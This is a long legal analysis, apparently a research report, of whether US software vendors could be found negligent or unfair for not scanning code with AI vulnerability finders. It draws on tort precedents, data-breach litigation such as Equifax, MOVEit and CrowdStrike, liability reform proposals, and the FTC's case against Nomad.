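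The evidence of causation was unusually good. Four other tows took shelter that day, and at least three of their masters did so after receiving the milder morning forecast or a similar one. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a report like the evening one. A software plaintiff would need comparable evidence that a scan would have exposed the flaw and that the vendor would have fixed it in time.

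The tugs did have radios, but no one was responsible for keeping them in working order. A vendor that buys a scanner and leaves its reports unread is in much the same position. The comparison is less helpful on the burden of responding to a warning. A tug master who heard the forecast only had to wait behind the breakwater, while a vendor with 40 confirmed flaws may need months of engineering to fix them.

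The barges were in poor condition, and their pumps failed when the crews needed them, so their owner recovered only half its loss from the tugs' owner. A court could likewise fault both a vendor for failing to search its code and a clinic for taking too long to install the patch.

### What an industry's custom proves

Peters (2024) explains in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that in an ordinary injury case, a defendant's adherence to custom is relevant but does not bind the jury. If few comparable vendors scan their code, that is some evidence that scanning is expensive, unreliable or difficult to arrange. If most do, a defendant will struggle to argue that scanning was impractical or unknown. Neither fact settles whether the defendant was careless. *The T.J. Hooper* is still good authority for this, and Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* lists later citations, including an Ohio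 appeal over a train derailment in 1999.

Security Boulevard predicts that failing to use AI security tools may count as negligent once they become the industry standard. Most plaintiffs probably wouldn't feel confident of winning until then, but Hand's reasoning would let a court find negligence sooner. His reasoning also weakens a common excuse for slow patching. The clinic's 19 days may be ordinary, but a court could decide that operators in general are too slow.

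Courts have traditionally treated doctors differently, letting the profession's customary practice set the standard of care. Peters gives two main reasons: lay jurors are poorly placed to condemn a treatment that most doctors use, and courts have trusted doctors to put patients' interests ahead of profit. The Arizona Supreme Court relied on the second reason in a 1985 case against Volkswagen to explain why automotive engineers could not set their own legal standard.

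Software developers are more like those engineers than like doctors. Their work is hard for a juror to assess, but an expert witness can help with that. Developers usually write code for companies that earn more by shipping it sooner, which gives courts a reason not to defer to the industry at all.

Even in medicine, custom is losing its special status. Peters reports that by 2000 about 40% of states used the language of reasonable care. Nebraska's highest court, however, still defined the standard by customary practice in 2018. Peters objects to custom partly because it protects outdated methods. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of strict glucose control, only a quarter of diabetic patients were getting the recommended number of tests each year.

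In May 2024 the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, professors and lawyers, approved a restatement of medical malpractice law that bases the standard of care on what similar providers regard as competent. *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a teaching page from UNLV's law school, describes this standard as informed by custom but not determined by it. Under the restatement, a doctor can cite compliance with an authoritative guideline as evidence of proper care, but a patient cannot use the guideline to establish a violation, according to Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025). If courts applied this rule to software, a vendor could defend itself by showing that it followed a recognised guide to secure development, but ignoring a guide that recommended AI scanning would not by itself establish negligence.

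### The eye test in *Helling v. Carey*

The boldest use of Hand's reasoning was against doctors. From 1963, Barbara Helling saw her ophthalmologists about irritation from her contact lenses. They first measured her eye pressure in October 1968, when she was 32, and found that glaucoma had already destroyed most of her sight. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had glaucoma.

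In *Helling v. Carey* (Hunter, 1974), a jury found for the doctors, but the Washington Supreme Court reversed, quoting *The T.J. Hooper*. The court reasoned that the pressure test was simple, inexpensive and harmless, so reasonable prudence required it whatever the profession did. It held the doctors negligent as a matter of law and sent the case back only to decide damages.

This decision is a weak precedent for a plaintiff arguing that software should have been scanned with AI, although it looks ideal. There are good reasons to criticize it, and Healthcare Perspectives Blog notes that the restatement's own commentary calls it "roundly criticized" and anomalous.

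The court emphasised that the one patient with glaucoma deserved protection, but it did not add up the cost of testing everyone else. By its own figure, doctors would have to test about 25,000 young patients to find one case. If each test cost $10 (an invented price), the tests would cost $250,000, before any follow-up appointments. That may be a fair price for saving someone's sight, but the court never made the comparison that Hand's formula requires.

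It was also too confident in the test. Hunter wrote that there was "no doubt" the test could detect evidence of glaucoma. Campos-Outcalt and Carmichael (1981), in *New Perspectives on Glaucoma Screening*, reported that only about one in ten people with raised eye pressure has the disease, and concluded that screening by pressure was justified only alongside a visual field test. In 2005 a US expert panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening adults for glaucoma (Guirguis-Blake, 2005, *Rationale for the USPSTF Recommendation on Screening for Glaucoma*).

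Some of the judges in the majority were uneasy too. In a concurring opinion, Justice Utter called it illogical to say that doctors who had taken all their profession's usual precautions had failed to use reasonable care. He thought the court was imposing something close to strict liability, because the doctors were better able to bear the loss than the patient.

In 1975 the state legislature passed a statute meant to nullify the decision, as Peizer (1975) explains in *Physicians and Surgeons*. The original bill tied the standard to the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession, but the final version referred to what they "possessed". In *Gates v. Jensen*, Horowitz (1979) held that this wording still allowed the *Helling* rule, since ophthalmologists possessed the skill to give the tests even if they did not usually give them. Two justices objected that the court was defying the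 legislature. The court later read another statute as adopting the *Helling* principle, according to LexPlug's *Harris v. Groth*, so *Helling* has survived better in Washington than its reputation elsewhere would suggest.

*Gates* is the better guide to bug finding. Elisabeth Gates was 54, very short-sighted and therefore at greater risk of glaucoma, and her first pressure reading was borderline. Her doctor could have used two other tests, both cheap and free of risk, but used neither. The court said that a jury should have been allowed to decide whether he was negligent, after considering the tests' cost, ease of use, reliability and risk to the patient.

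Those factors and the emphasis on a warning sign apply well to an AI scan. Suppose a receptionist had told the clinic's vendor that typing O'Brien into the search box produced a database error. The vendor would then have had good reason to check that part of the code, at a small fraction of the price of scanning the whole product. A claim that it ignored the complaint would be much stronger than a claim that it should have scanned everything without a warning.

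An AI scan is also more likely to find a problem than a glaucoma test was in Helling's case. Glaucoma was very rare in Helling's age group, whereas AI found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox. A first scan of a large, neglected program will probably find real flaws. An attacker is unlikely to use any particular one, so a vendor has a better excuse for postponing a minor repair than for refusing to scan.

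### When a machine outperforms a person

Legal scholars wrote about machines as a benchmark for human care before current bug-finding tools existed. *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, argues that malpractice law will require machine diagnosis once it is demonstrably better than that of doctors. A doctor who skipped it without a good excuse would risk liability for any missed disease, so hospitals and insurers would soon insist on it. The paper cites the example of X-rays, which courts expected doctors to use for fractures very soon after the technology arrived.

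They have reservations about this. If machines took over diagnosis, fewer doctors would train in the specialty, leaving less human judgment to check the machines' errors against. They therefore want the law to require meaningful participation by a doctor.

Their argument depends on the machine outperforming the person it might replace. A bug scanner does not have to outperform anyone, because a vendor can run it alongside its human reviewers and older tools. The radio on a tug was worth having because it gave the master information he would otherwise have missed, even though it could not navigate better than he did. An AI scanner that found fewer flaws than a good human tester could still be part of reasonable care if it found different ones cheaply enough.

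The case for requiring an added check depends on how much that check would reduce the probability of harm (ΔP). For a program as heavily audited as curl, another scan would reduce it only slightly. A vendor that has never had its code tested cannot easily argue the same about its own product.

Froomkin and colleagues also set aside, as distracting, the case of a machine that misses less but raises more false alarms. In bug finding this is the ordinary case, and someone has to pay to sort the results. That is one reason a standard requiring both human and machine review fits software well. Froomkin and colleagues think this combination would become the legal standard wherever it did demonstrably better than the machine alone, unless it was prohibitively expensive. People still have to check the AI's findings and patches, and they know things about the customer's business that can't be learned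 from the code. A vendor that dismissed its security reviewers after buying a scanner might therefore be in breach for removing a useful check.

Abbott (2018) goes further in *The Reasonable Computer*, arguing that once computers are safer than people and "practical to substitute", courts should judge human defendants by what a computer would have done. The law would not force anyone to automate, but people who carried on without a computer might be liable despite their best efforts. In his main example, a motorist who hit a pedestrian would be liable if a self-driving car would have stopped, however carefully the motorist drove.

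For software, this standard would make a vendor liable whenever its human reviewers missed a flaw that an AI model would have found. But a model's findings vary from run to run, as they did in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD. With enough runs, a "reasonable computer" might find almost any flaw, so the standard has to specify how much searching is reasonable. To decide that, a court would again have to use Hand's comparison of cost and risk.

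Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, would impose a duty to adopt AI only where institutions have endorsed it and doctors have enough information to judge for themselves whether to use it. The information condition is easier to meet for software than for medicine, because a scanner's report can include steps that reproduce the flaw, and an engineer can follow them without understanding how the model works. The endorsement condition would delay any duty until some respected body had recommended AI scanning. Vendors would welcome that certainty, but the court in *The T.J. Hooper* did not require such a recommendation.

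None of this requires a new branch of negligence law. Casey (2019) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that protecting accident victims does not require overturning conventional liability for machines, and Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly in *Law Proofing the Future* for relying on general legal principles when technology changes. Bug finding supports them to the extent that a court can ask whether a vendor should have bought an additional safety check without deciding whether a computer can be "reasonable".

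### Objections to requiring a scan

Once a breach has revealed which flaw mattered, hindsight may lead a jury to assume that any decent search would have found it. Judge Learned Hand was susceptible to the same problem in *The T.J. Hooper*. He wrote in 1932 that a suitable radio "can now be got at small cost", although the barges in the case had sunk in 1928, and he gave no price for either year.

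A court can limit the danger by requiring the plaintiff's expert to reconstruct the search fairly. The expert should use a model the vendor could have bought at the time, run it on the code as it then stood, and give it no hint about where the flaw lies. The expert should also disclose how many runs the search took and what else the model flagged, so that the jury considers the expense of the whole search. Evidence of what similar vendors were doing before the breach would also help, as evidence about the four tows that took shelter helped the court in 1932.

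**False alarms.** A test that is usually right can give mostly false alarms when what it tests for is rare. The Incidental Economist's *Screening* quotes a calculation by Steven Woolf and Russell Harris for a disease that affects 0.6% of people. If a test detected 90% of cases and correctly cleared 96% of healthy people, 88% of its positive results would be wrong.

Code is a more favourable subject, because vulnerabilities are common and a scanner can often prove that one is real by triggering it, but error rates vary widely between programs. The cost of checking false alarms counts towards B and can change the outcome. If $200,000 of the $300,000 in the worked example paid for sorting the findings, and false alarms doubled that work, the total cost would reach $800,000 and the scan would no longer pass the test. A vendor would have a respectable defence if it had tried a scanner and kept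 records of poor results, but not if it had merely assumed the results would be poor.

A rule written with Mozilla in mind could ruin a company with three employees. The formula already partly accounts for this. If the worst likely breach would cost $4 million rather than $80 million, cutting its yearly chance from 2% to 1% is worth only $40,000. A small program also costs less to scan. But L depends on the harm to others, so a tiny vendor whose product holds a million patient records can expect little leniency for its size.

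Under medicine's locality rule, courts once compared a small-town doctor with doctors in similar places rather than with specialists at city hospitals. Froomkin and colleagues describe how courts largely abandoned the rule for specialists as medical training became more uniform. Small software vendors may similarly find it harder to justify a lower standard of care as ordinary commercial scanners become easier to buy and use.

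Nobody is careless for failing to use a tool they could not obtain, so a plaintiff should not judge a vendor outside Anthropic's early-access programme by what Mythos Preview could have found. But the vendor would still have to explain why it did not use the AI tools already on sale, and lack of access has been a weaker defence since Mythos 5 reached Anthropic's business customers in August. For a breach in 2026, what a court can expect of the vendor may depend on exactly when it shipped the code and when it last could have fixed it.

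AI bug-finding tools change every few months, so a vendor might finish a careful scan in June and see a better model released in July. It would be unreasonable to demand a new scan after every model release, particularly when much of the apparent improvement may come from spending more on the search. Courts are more likely to require a practice, such as scanning before each major software release and at sensible intervals afterwards, than a particular model.

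A new model may help a vendor find bugs that its last scan missed, but it also raises the chance that attackers will find and exploit them. P, the probability of harm, can therefore increase even if the code stays the same, just as a moored barge is more likely to break loose when a storm is coming. A vendor that scanned carefully in June and has changed nothing since may still need to scan again in December.

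## Why software vendors rarely face a negligence verdict in the United States

A plaintiff has to get past several other barriers before a jury can consider whether a vendor should have scanned its code with AI. Most of these barriers depend on who is suing and what kind of loss they suffered, so cheap bug finding barely affects them. It matters more when the plaintiff has to prove that scanning the code would have prevented the harm.

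No American court appears to have ruled yet that failing to run an AI scan breached a vendor's duty of care. In 2026, Simon and colleagues wrote only that plaintiffs may make that argument. The best-known cases concern events in 2017, 2023 and 2024, before vendors could buy the scanners now on sale, so the plaintiffs alleged more ordinary failures.

### Standing

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that can be traced to the defendant. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages for the false alerts because the bureau had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in the bureau's files.

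Victims of data theft fall between these two groups, since a criminal has their data but may never use it. In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), the federal appeals court in Boston let a patient sue over stolen data that nobody had yet misused, partly because someone had already misused another patient's data from the same theft. Timing can also matter, as it did in the early MOVEit suits that Judge Burroughs dismissed.

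AI bug finding does not lower this barrier, so discovering thousands more flaws will not necessarily create many new plaintiffs. Suppose a scan reveals that the clinic's search box has been open to strangers for six years. Unless someone used it to take records, the patients have no injury they can sue over in federal court.

### Duty to strangers

Courts find a duty most readily when the defendant itself held the plaintiff's data, as the credit bureau Equifax did. On 7 March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a free component for building websites, released a patch for a severe flaw. Equifax scanned its systems for the flaw about a week later but missed the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files. Attackers broke in through that website in May and took data on about 147 million people before Equifax noticed the intrusion at the end of July.

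In January 2019 Thomas Thrash, a federal judge in Atlanta, refused to dismiss the consumers' negligence claims. He reasoned that Equifax could foresee such a theft and had a duty to guard against it. Equifax then settled, so no jury decided whether the company had been negligent. It agreed to put at least $380.5 million into a fund for consumers, and an appeals court upheld most of the settlement in 2021.

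Other courts have disagreed about this duty. Four months after Thrash's ruling, Georgia's Supreme Court held in *Department of Labor v. McConnell* that state law imposes no general duty to protect everyone from unreasonable risks of harm. It rejected a claim over a state employee's email that had exposed thousands of Social Security numbers. Pennsylvania's highest court had taken a broader view in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), holding that an employer that required staff to provide personal data and stored it on an internet-connected computer had to use reasonable care to protect it.

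A software vendor is further removed from the victims than the business that uses its software. The clinic's patients never dealt with the company that made its appointment system, and that company may never have held their records. The MOVEit litigation is the most important current test of whether such people can sue the vendor. In July 2025 Burroughs let negligence claims proceed against Progress Software, as Grande reported, and against companies that had used its tool. According to *Court Responds to Defendants' Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), a summary by Hagens Berman, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, she found it plausible that the "direct users" of MOVEit had failed to take reasonable measures to protect the data.

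The case has since narrowed. In its report for the quarter ending 31 May 2026, Progress Software (2026) told investors that Burroughs had dismissed further claims in January after the company asked her to reconsider. That brought the total to 23 of the 33 test claims dismissed "in whole or in part", so at least ten remain intact and an unknown number of others survive in part. The parties had until 29 September to gather evidence and were due to argue into the last quarter of the year over whether the plaintiffs could sue as a class. Progress did not expect the litigation to end within twelve months, so a verdict against it before mid-2027 is unlikely.

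Several companies that chose and used the flawed software, but did not write it, have already settled claims. According to Law360's *IN RE*, a page that tracks the litigation, Bank of America and the accounting firm EY agreed in April 2026 to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, or about $12.50 each before legal fees. The page also lists earlier settlements of $8.5 million by a Microsoft subsidiary, $5.25 million by Cadence Bank and $2.4 million by a family-owned bank in Nebraska.

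The MOVEit flaw has cost Progress Software little so far. In the first half of its 2026 financial year, the company recorded $2.6 million of expenses from the flaw, after insurance payments, and spent $99.3 million on product development. Current legal costs alone give it little financial reason to search its code more thoroughly, though a large settlement could change that.

AI might slightly help a plaintiff establish that a vendor owed a duty of care. A judge who bases duty on foreseeability, as Thrash did, could reason that a theft is more foreseeable when both the vendor and the thieves can find flaws cheaply. But cheaper scans would not ease a judge's worry that a vendor would owe a duty to millions of strangers.

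### The economic loss rule

Musser points out that American tort law seldom makes developers pay for the financial losses their faulty code causes. The main reason is the economic loss rule, which usually bars a plaintiff who has lost only money from recovering it in a negligence suit. The rule does not apply to bodily injury or damage to the plaintiff's other property.

Under the economic loss rule, the same bug can lead to different results depending on what it damages. If a clinic's appointment system crashes and the clinic loses a week's bookings, the loss is purely financial and the clinic will probably have to rely on its contract. If thieves copy the records and patients pay for credit monitoring, many courts will treat that loss as purely financial too. If an intruder changes a patient's recorded allergy and a doctor then prescribes a drug that injures the patient, the rule does not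 bar a negligence claim for the injury.

One justification for the rule is that commercial parties should divide financial risks in their contract, where they can adjust the price to match. Another is that a single mistake can spread financial losses almost without limit. After thieves stole payment card data from the retailer TJX, banks sued to recover their fraud losses. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Boston upheld the dismissal of their negligence claim because their losses were purely economic.

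Some courts make an exception to the economic loss rule when the duty exists independently of any contract. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court used that reasoning in *Dittman*, and Judge Thrash used it in the Equifax case. Both defendants held the plaintiffs' data, however, so a vendor that only supplied the software can argue that the exception does not apply to it.

Cheap scanning doesn't change whether a loss is financial, so it leaves the rule intact, but it does give reformers a new argument. Customers can bargain sensibly over risk only if they can judge the product, and AI may widen the gap between what vendors and customers know about it. For instance, the clinic's vendor can scan its own code with Claude Security, but the clinic is not allowed to scan it. This argument might persuade a legislature, but a trial judge bound by precedent can do little with it.

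The first successful negligence claim over a vendor's failure to scan its code with AI may therefore concern software that can physically injure someone, such as the controls of an insulin pump, even though most breaches involve stolen data.

### Licence terms

A vendor is well protected against both the clinic and its patients. The clinic's direct relationship with the vendor makes a duty easier to prove, but the clinic probably also accepted a licence that disclaims most liability and caps the rest. The patients accepted no such licence, but they are strangers to the vendor, and their claims face the problems of duty and economic loss.

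Open-source developers have even more protection. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) attributes their long freedom from tort claims to ideological commitments and "sticky license terms", and adds that the code is free, noncommercial and often anonymous. The volunteer who wrote the clinic's search component could probably rely on all of these protections, which can still apply even if AI finds the flaw.

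Courts in many states refuse to enforce a disclaimer of liability for gross negligence, meaning a failure to take even slight care. That limit is at issue in Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike over the faulty update of July 2024, which forced the airline to cancel about 7,000 flights. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had first tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025, Georgia state judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that this allegation was enough to state a claim for gross negligence. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her as applying the "indulgent standards applicable to a motion to dismiss", so she did not decide whether the allegation was true.

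Delta's claim for computer trespass also survived. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that part of a fraud claim, over an alleged promise not to install an "unauthorized back door", survived too. Connor Jones reported in The Register that Ellerbe had dismissed the claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission. News outlets disagreed about who had won, and Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised the dismissed claims and suggested that the contract would cap any damages.

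Whether gross negligence is among the surviving claims matters more than how many survive, because that claim gives Delta its best chance of escaping the cap. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that Delta would recover "single-digit millions" at most, or about 1% of what it seeks. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) told investors that it still faced lawsuits over the outage.

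Airline passengers had less success. According to CrowdStrike (2025), a federal court in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025 because a federal airline deregulation law overrides state-law claims related to airline services. The court applied that law even though the passengers had sued a software company rather than an airline.

AI search could weaken a disclaimer in extreme cases. A vendor that ran a scan, confirmed a critical flaw in its login page and ignored it for a year would struggle to show even slight care. A vendor that used ordinary tests but no AI scanner would be much safer, because gross negligence requires far more than falling behind good practice. AI scans are not yet as routine as testing an update on one computer, but if they become so, skipping them altogether might eventually count as gross negligence.

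### The hacker as an intervening criminal

The old defense that a deliberate crime by someone else broke the chain of causation is now fairly weak in data breach cases. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a third party's crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime made the defendant's conduct negligent. This applies to a security flaw in a search box, which needs fixing mainly because someone might exploit it.

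The courts in *Dittman* and the Equifax case both rejected the defence that criminals had carried out the theft. AI weakens that defence further. If cheap models can turn a published patch into a working attack, a vendor cannot plausibly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable.

The attacker's skill still matters in deciding whether a vendor breached its duty of care. Linkos Group, whose software spread NotPetya, could argue that reasonable care would not have stopped Russian-sponsored hackers, although Ukrainian police said in 2017 that the company had ignored repeated warnings about its security. A vendor could make the same argument if a criminal used an unreleased AI model that no defender could obtain, but not if the model was on sale to the public.

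### Whether a scan would have prevented the breach

Even if a careful vendor would have run a scan, the plaintiff must show that the scan would have prevented this theft, though in a civil case they need only persuade the jury that this is more likely than not. For a flaw in a product already on sale, the scan has to find the flaw, the vendor has to recognise it as serious and release a patch in time, and the operator has to install the patch before the thieves exploit the flaw.

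Some invented figures show how the uncertainty builds up. Each percentage assumes that the previous step succeeded.

| Situation | Testing finds the flaw | Vendor releases a patch in time | Patch is installed in time | Breach prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older testing, clinic installs patches | 40% | 90% | 60% | 22% |
| AI scan, clinic installs patches | 95% | 90% | 60% | 51% |
| AI scan, vendor runs the system itself | 95% | 90% | 100% | 86% |

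AI bug finding turns a negligence claim that would clearly fail into one that barely succeeds. The claim is much stronger if the vendor runs the software on its own servers, because it can then install the patch itself. It is also stronger if the vendor could have run the scan before release, because it could have removed the flaw before any customer had the product. But if the product was released in 2020, a plaintiff cannot fault the vendor for not scanning it before release with a tool that came out in 2026, and can argue only that the vendor should have scanned the code later.

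The second column matters as much as the first. If the scanner listed the flaw third among 40 findings, a competent vendor would probably have dealt with it within weeks. The vendor might still not have reached it if it was number 900 on a list full of false alarms.

### Running a scan on old code

Plaintiffs in software cases have an unusual opportunity to prove the first step. No one can rerun the *Anna C* accident with a bargee aboard, but vendors normally keep old versions of their code, so an expert can scan the version that was in use before the breach. The vendor can do the same and may be able to show that the scanner misses the flaw.

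The number of runs can decide the result. If every run independently has a chance p of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one of n runs will do so is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each run has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, ten runs have an 18% chance and a hundred runs have an 87% chance. An expert who tried 500 times and shows the court the one successful run has proved very little about what a vendor would have found in the ten runs it would reasonably have paid for.

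The expert may use a better model than the vendor could have bought, and that model may already have been trained on descriptions of the flaw. Once a vendor discloses a flaw, people publish descriptions, patches and working attacks, and AI companies train later models on that material. A model trained in 2026 has probably processed many accounts of the MOVEit flaw, so if it flags the right lines in the 2023 code, it may be reproducing those accounts. Disconnecting the model from the internet would not prevent this, since the information is already in its parameters.

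The best solution is to use a model whose training ended before anyone disclosed the flaw. Open-weight models are particularly useful for this because anyone who kept the files can run the same version years later. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can withdraw the model, and the expert may then be unable to repeat the scan. Vendors that scan their code should therefore keep the reports and record the model version, settings and number of runs.

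If only a newer model is available, the expert can test it on similar flaws that were still secret when its training ended. If it finds those about as often as the disputed flaw, memorization probably doesn't explain the result. But because the models differ in ability, the result would show only that an AI model can find the flaw today. The plaintiff would need separate evidence, such as benchmark scores for both models, that an older model could have found it then.

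Federal judges can exclude unreliable expert evidence, and they consider whether others can test the method and how often it gives wrong answers. A repeatable scan with a measured success rate should do well on both criteria. It may be better evidence than an experienced engineer's opinion that any competent reviewer would have noticed the flaw, because such opinions are especially prone to hindsight bias.

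The evidence may come too late to help with the earlier barriers. A plaintiff usually cannot see a vendor's private code until the parties exchange evidence, which generally happens after the judge has refused to dismiss the case. Open-source components are an exception. The clinic's patients could scan the volunteer's search component before suing the vendor that built it into its product, and describe the results in their complaint.

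### Musser's and Dempsey's proposals

Reformers have proposed changing the law so that more of these cases succeed. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) explains that Congress could change how negligence or product liability applies to software, or have an agency set and enforce requirements. Most proposals would make developers responsible for vulnerabilities that hackers exploit, but not for other flaws. Musser calls this focus "misconceived" and "technically ambiguous".

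The CrowdStrike outage illustrates the problem with a duty limited to security. The faulty update caused a program to read memory outside its assigned area. Programmers treat that as a standard security weakness because attackers can sometimes exploit it, but no attacker was involved in the outage. Lawyers would have to argue about whether the error counted, even though the cancelled flights cost just as much either way. A duty that covered only hacking would protect the victims of NotPetya but leave Delta to rely on its contract, although the two incidents caused similar losses.

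Musser's criticism seems to imply a duty that depends on how careless the developer was and what harm followed, whether or not a criminal exploited the flaw. An AI scanner would suit such a duty well because it can find errors that crash a system as well as errors that let criminals in.

A broader duty would also increase the amount a vendor might owe. *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, 2025) points out that reformers have focused more on what should trigger liability than on what happens after a court finds it. The CrowdStrike outage caused roughly $10 billion in losses, while the company's net income in the quarter ending 30 April 2026 was about $28 million. If one mistake can cost a vendor hundreds of times its quarterly profit, even a small chance of a verdict could lead it to overspend on testing, raise its prices sharply or leave the market. A cap on damages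 would reduce that danger but leave customers with more of the loss.

James Dempsey, a cybersecurity lawyer, proposes a liability standard that starts with the product instead of the developer's conduct. *On Software Liabilities* (Schneier, 2024) describes the proposal as dividing vulnerabilities into three groups: easy ones that the vendor should have found and fixed, hard ones that it could not reasonably have found, and those in between. The legal minimum would cover the easy ones and would be based partly on a list of common software weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation maintains under a government contract. Above that minimum, a safe harbour would limit the liability of vendors that had followed good development practices.

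The clinic's search box would almost certainly fall below the minimum. It has an SQL injection flaw, a weakness that MITRE has listed for years and that MOVEit also had. The flaw's presence in the product would be enough, so a patient would not have to prove that a reasonable vendor would have bought an AI scanner.

The proposal has a practical advantage over ordinary negligence, which can require a company to search for unknown risks but gives it little idea how hard to look. Just Security's *Bugs in the Software Liability Debate* warns that without objective evidence about which measures work, companies will supply evidence that suits them. AI scanning is an example, because Anthropic both sells the scans and publishes most of the figures about them. A fixed list of prohibited weaknesses leaves companies less room to rely on such evidence.

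AI makes Dempsey's three groups of flaws harder to separate. A flaw that went unnoticed in OpenBSD for 27 years looked like one that no vendor could reasonably be expected to find, until Anthropic's inexpensive search found it. Some flaws will move from the hard group to the middle one, and perhaps from there to the easy one. If the safe harbour's list of good practices stayed the same, a vendor could follow a 2024 checklist, skip the AI scan and still keep its protection. Legislators would then have stopped the standard of care from rising just as better tools became available. They could avoid this by requiring regular updates to the list, but vendors would lose some of the certainty that makes a safe harbour attractive.

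Musser's objection also applies to a minimum standard based on security weaknesses, since such a standard would miss a calculation error that halved every patient's prescribed dose. But courts could apply Dempsey's approach more easily, and it covers many of the most damaging mistakes. If Congress had to choose one approach, a short list of prohibited flaws would be a sensible start, provided it did not prevent claims over serious errors not on the list.

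### Federal policy since 2023

In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration proposed working with Congress on a law that would stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and would set higher standards of care for high-risk uses. Companies that developed and maintained their software securely would get a safe harbour. The administration also said that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer whose component ends up in a commercial product, so in the clinic's case the vendor would have been responsible, not the volunteer.

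Such a law would have removed the barrier that matters most to business customers, but it met strong opposition. Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* argued that a legal duty of care would let the government dictate how people write software, and that this raises a serious First Amendment problem because code is a form of writing. The objection is strongest against rules that prescribe how to program, and much weaker against a rule that makes a company pay when its defective product injures someone, because publishers of ordinary products have no general right to cause such injuries without liability.

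Congress had still not created the proposed liability when Musser's article appeared in November 2025, and the Trump administration had moved away from prescribing how vendors should develop software. In June 2025 Trump amended an order that Biden had signed in his last week in office, removing plans to make federal suppliers submit detailed evidence of their secure development practices. The White House called those requirements burdensome and said they favoured compliance checklists over genuine investment in security. The change did not affect negligence law, only government purchasing, but it makes a federal duty to scan code look unlikely for now.

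## Reasonable security under the FTC and US state law

Congress has never passed a general law requiring secure software, but the FTC has enforced something close to one for more than twenty years under the FTC Act of 1914. The agency avoids most of the barriers that stop private plaintiffs, since it doesn't need a contract with the vendor and the economic loss rule doesn't apply to it. The clinic's patients might have no chance of winning a negligence claim against the vendor even though the FTC has a good case against it.

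### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC can rely on either ground. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A vendor that advertises yearly security tests and never runs them has deceived its customers even if nobody breaks in.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC attorney Fair (2019) traces this three-part test to a policy statement the agency issued in 1980.

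The second part is usually easy to satisfy because consumers cannot inspect a company's security. A cheap tool can count against a company under the third part. Poor security can benefit consumers in some ways, since a company that spends less on security may charge less or release new features sooner. In the worked example, the vendor could prevent $800,000 of expected harm by spending $600,000 a year to scan and fix its code. If it didn't, consumers would lose overall even if it passed on the whole saving in lower prices. If better tools cut the cost to $200,000, consumers could gain at most $200,000 from the vendor's neglect, while the harm would stay the same.

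This is close to Hand's comparison of cost and risk in negligence, but the FTC can act before any theft if injury is likely.

### How Nomad tested its code

The FTC's case against Illusory Systems, a Utah company that does business as Nomad, shows how closely the agency will examine the way a company writes software. Nomad ran a bridge for moving assets between blockchains, the shared ledgers that record who owns a cryptocurrency. When a user sent an asset to the bridge, automated programs called smart contracts locked it up and issued a substitute on the other blockchain. If these programs accepted a forged message as genuine, they would release other people's money.

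According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc.*, Nomad released new code on 21 June 2022 in response to a security audit. The code interacted badly with an entry already stored in one of the contracts. That contract then stopped checking whether messages were genuine and would carry out any message it had not already processed.

Hackers began exploiting the flaw on 1 August. As word of the method spread, others sent hundreds of near-identical transactions, and within hours they had taken about $186 million, almost everything in the bridge. Some were "white hat" hackers who took assets to protect them from thieves and later returned them. Nomad recovered about $37.5 million, but its users lost more than $100 million.

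The FTC's first criticism was that Nomad had not written adequate unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. Nomad's tests mostly confirmed that a contract accepted valid messages, but did not check whether it would also accept certain invalid ones. This is like testing the clinic's search box with the name Smith but never with O'Brien. Months before the attack, an engineer had told the chief executive that a lack of testing had let an earlier serious vulnerability reach users.

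Nomad also had no clear process for receiving vulnerability reports from outsiders, too few security staff and no switch that could stop the bridge. It learned of the attack from a social media user, and its lead engineers at first debated whether the screenshots were fake. An engineer on a plane then had to send pieces of code to a colleague by chat, and the bridge was empty before they could shut it down.

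The FTC called these development practices unfair. It also called Nomad's advertising deceptive because the company had described itself as "security-first" and quoted its chief executive as saying "We're secure... period". The Federal Register notice describes the case as being about "software development practices". Section 5 may therefore cover how a vendor develops software as well as how it stores customers' data.

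The complaint's only sentence on cost asserts that "readily available and relatively low-cost measures" could have prevented or mitigated the failures. It gives no prices. The FTC could better support the same claim about an AI scan, because Anthropic has published the cost of some of its searches.

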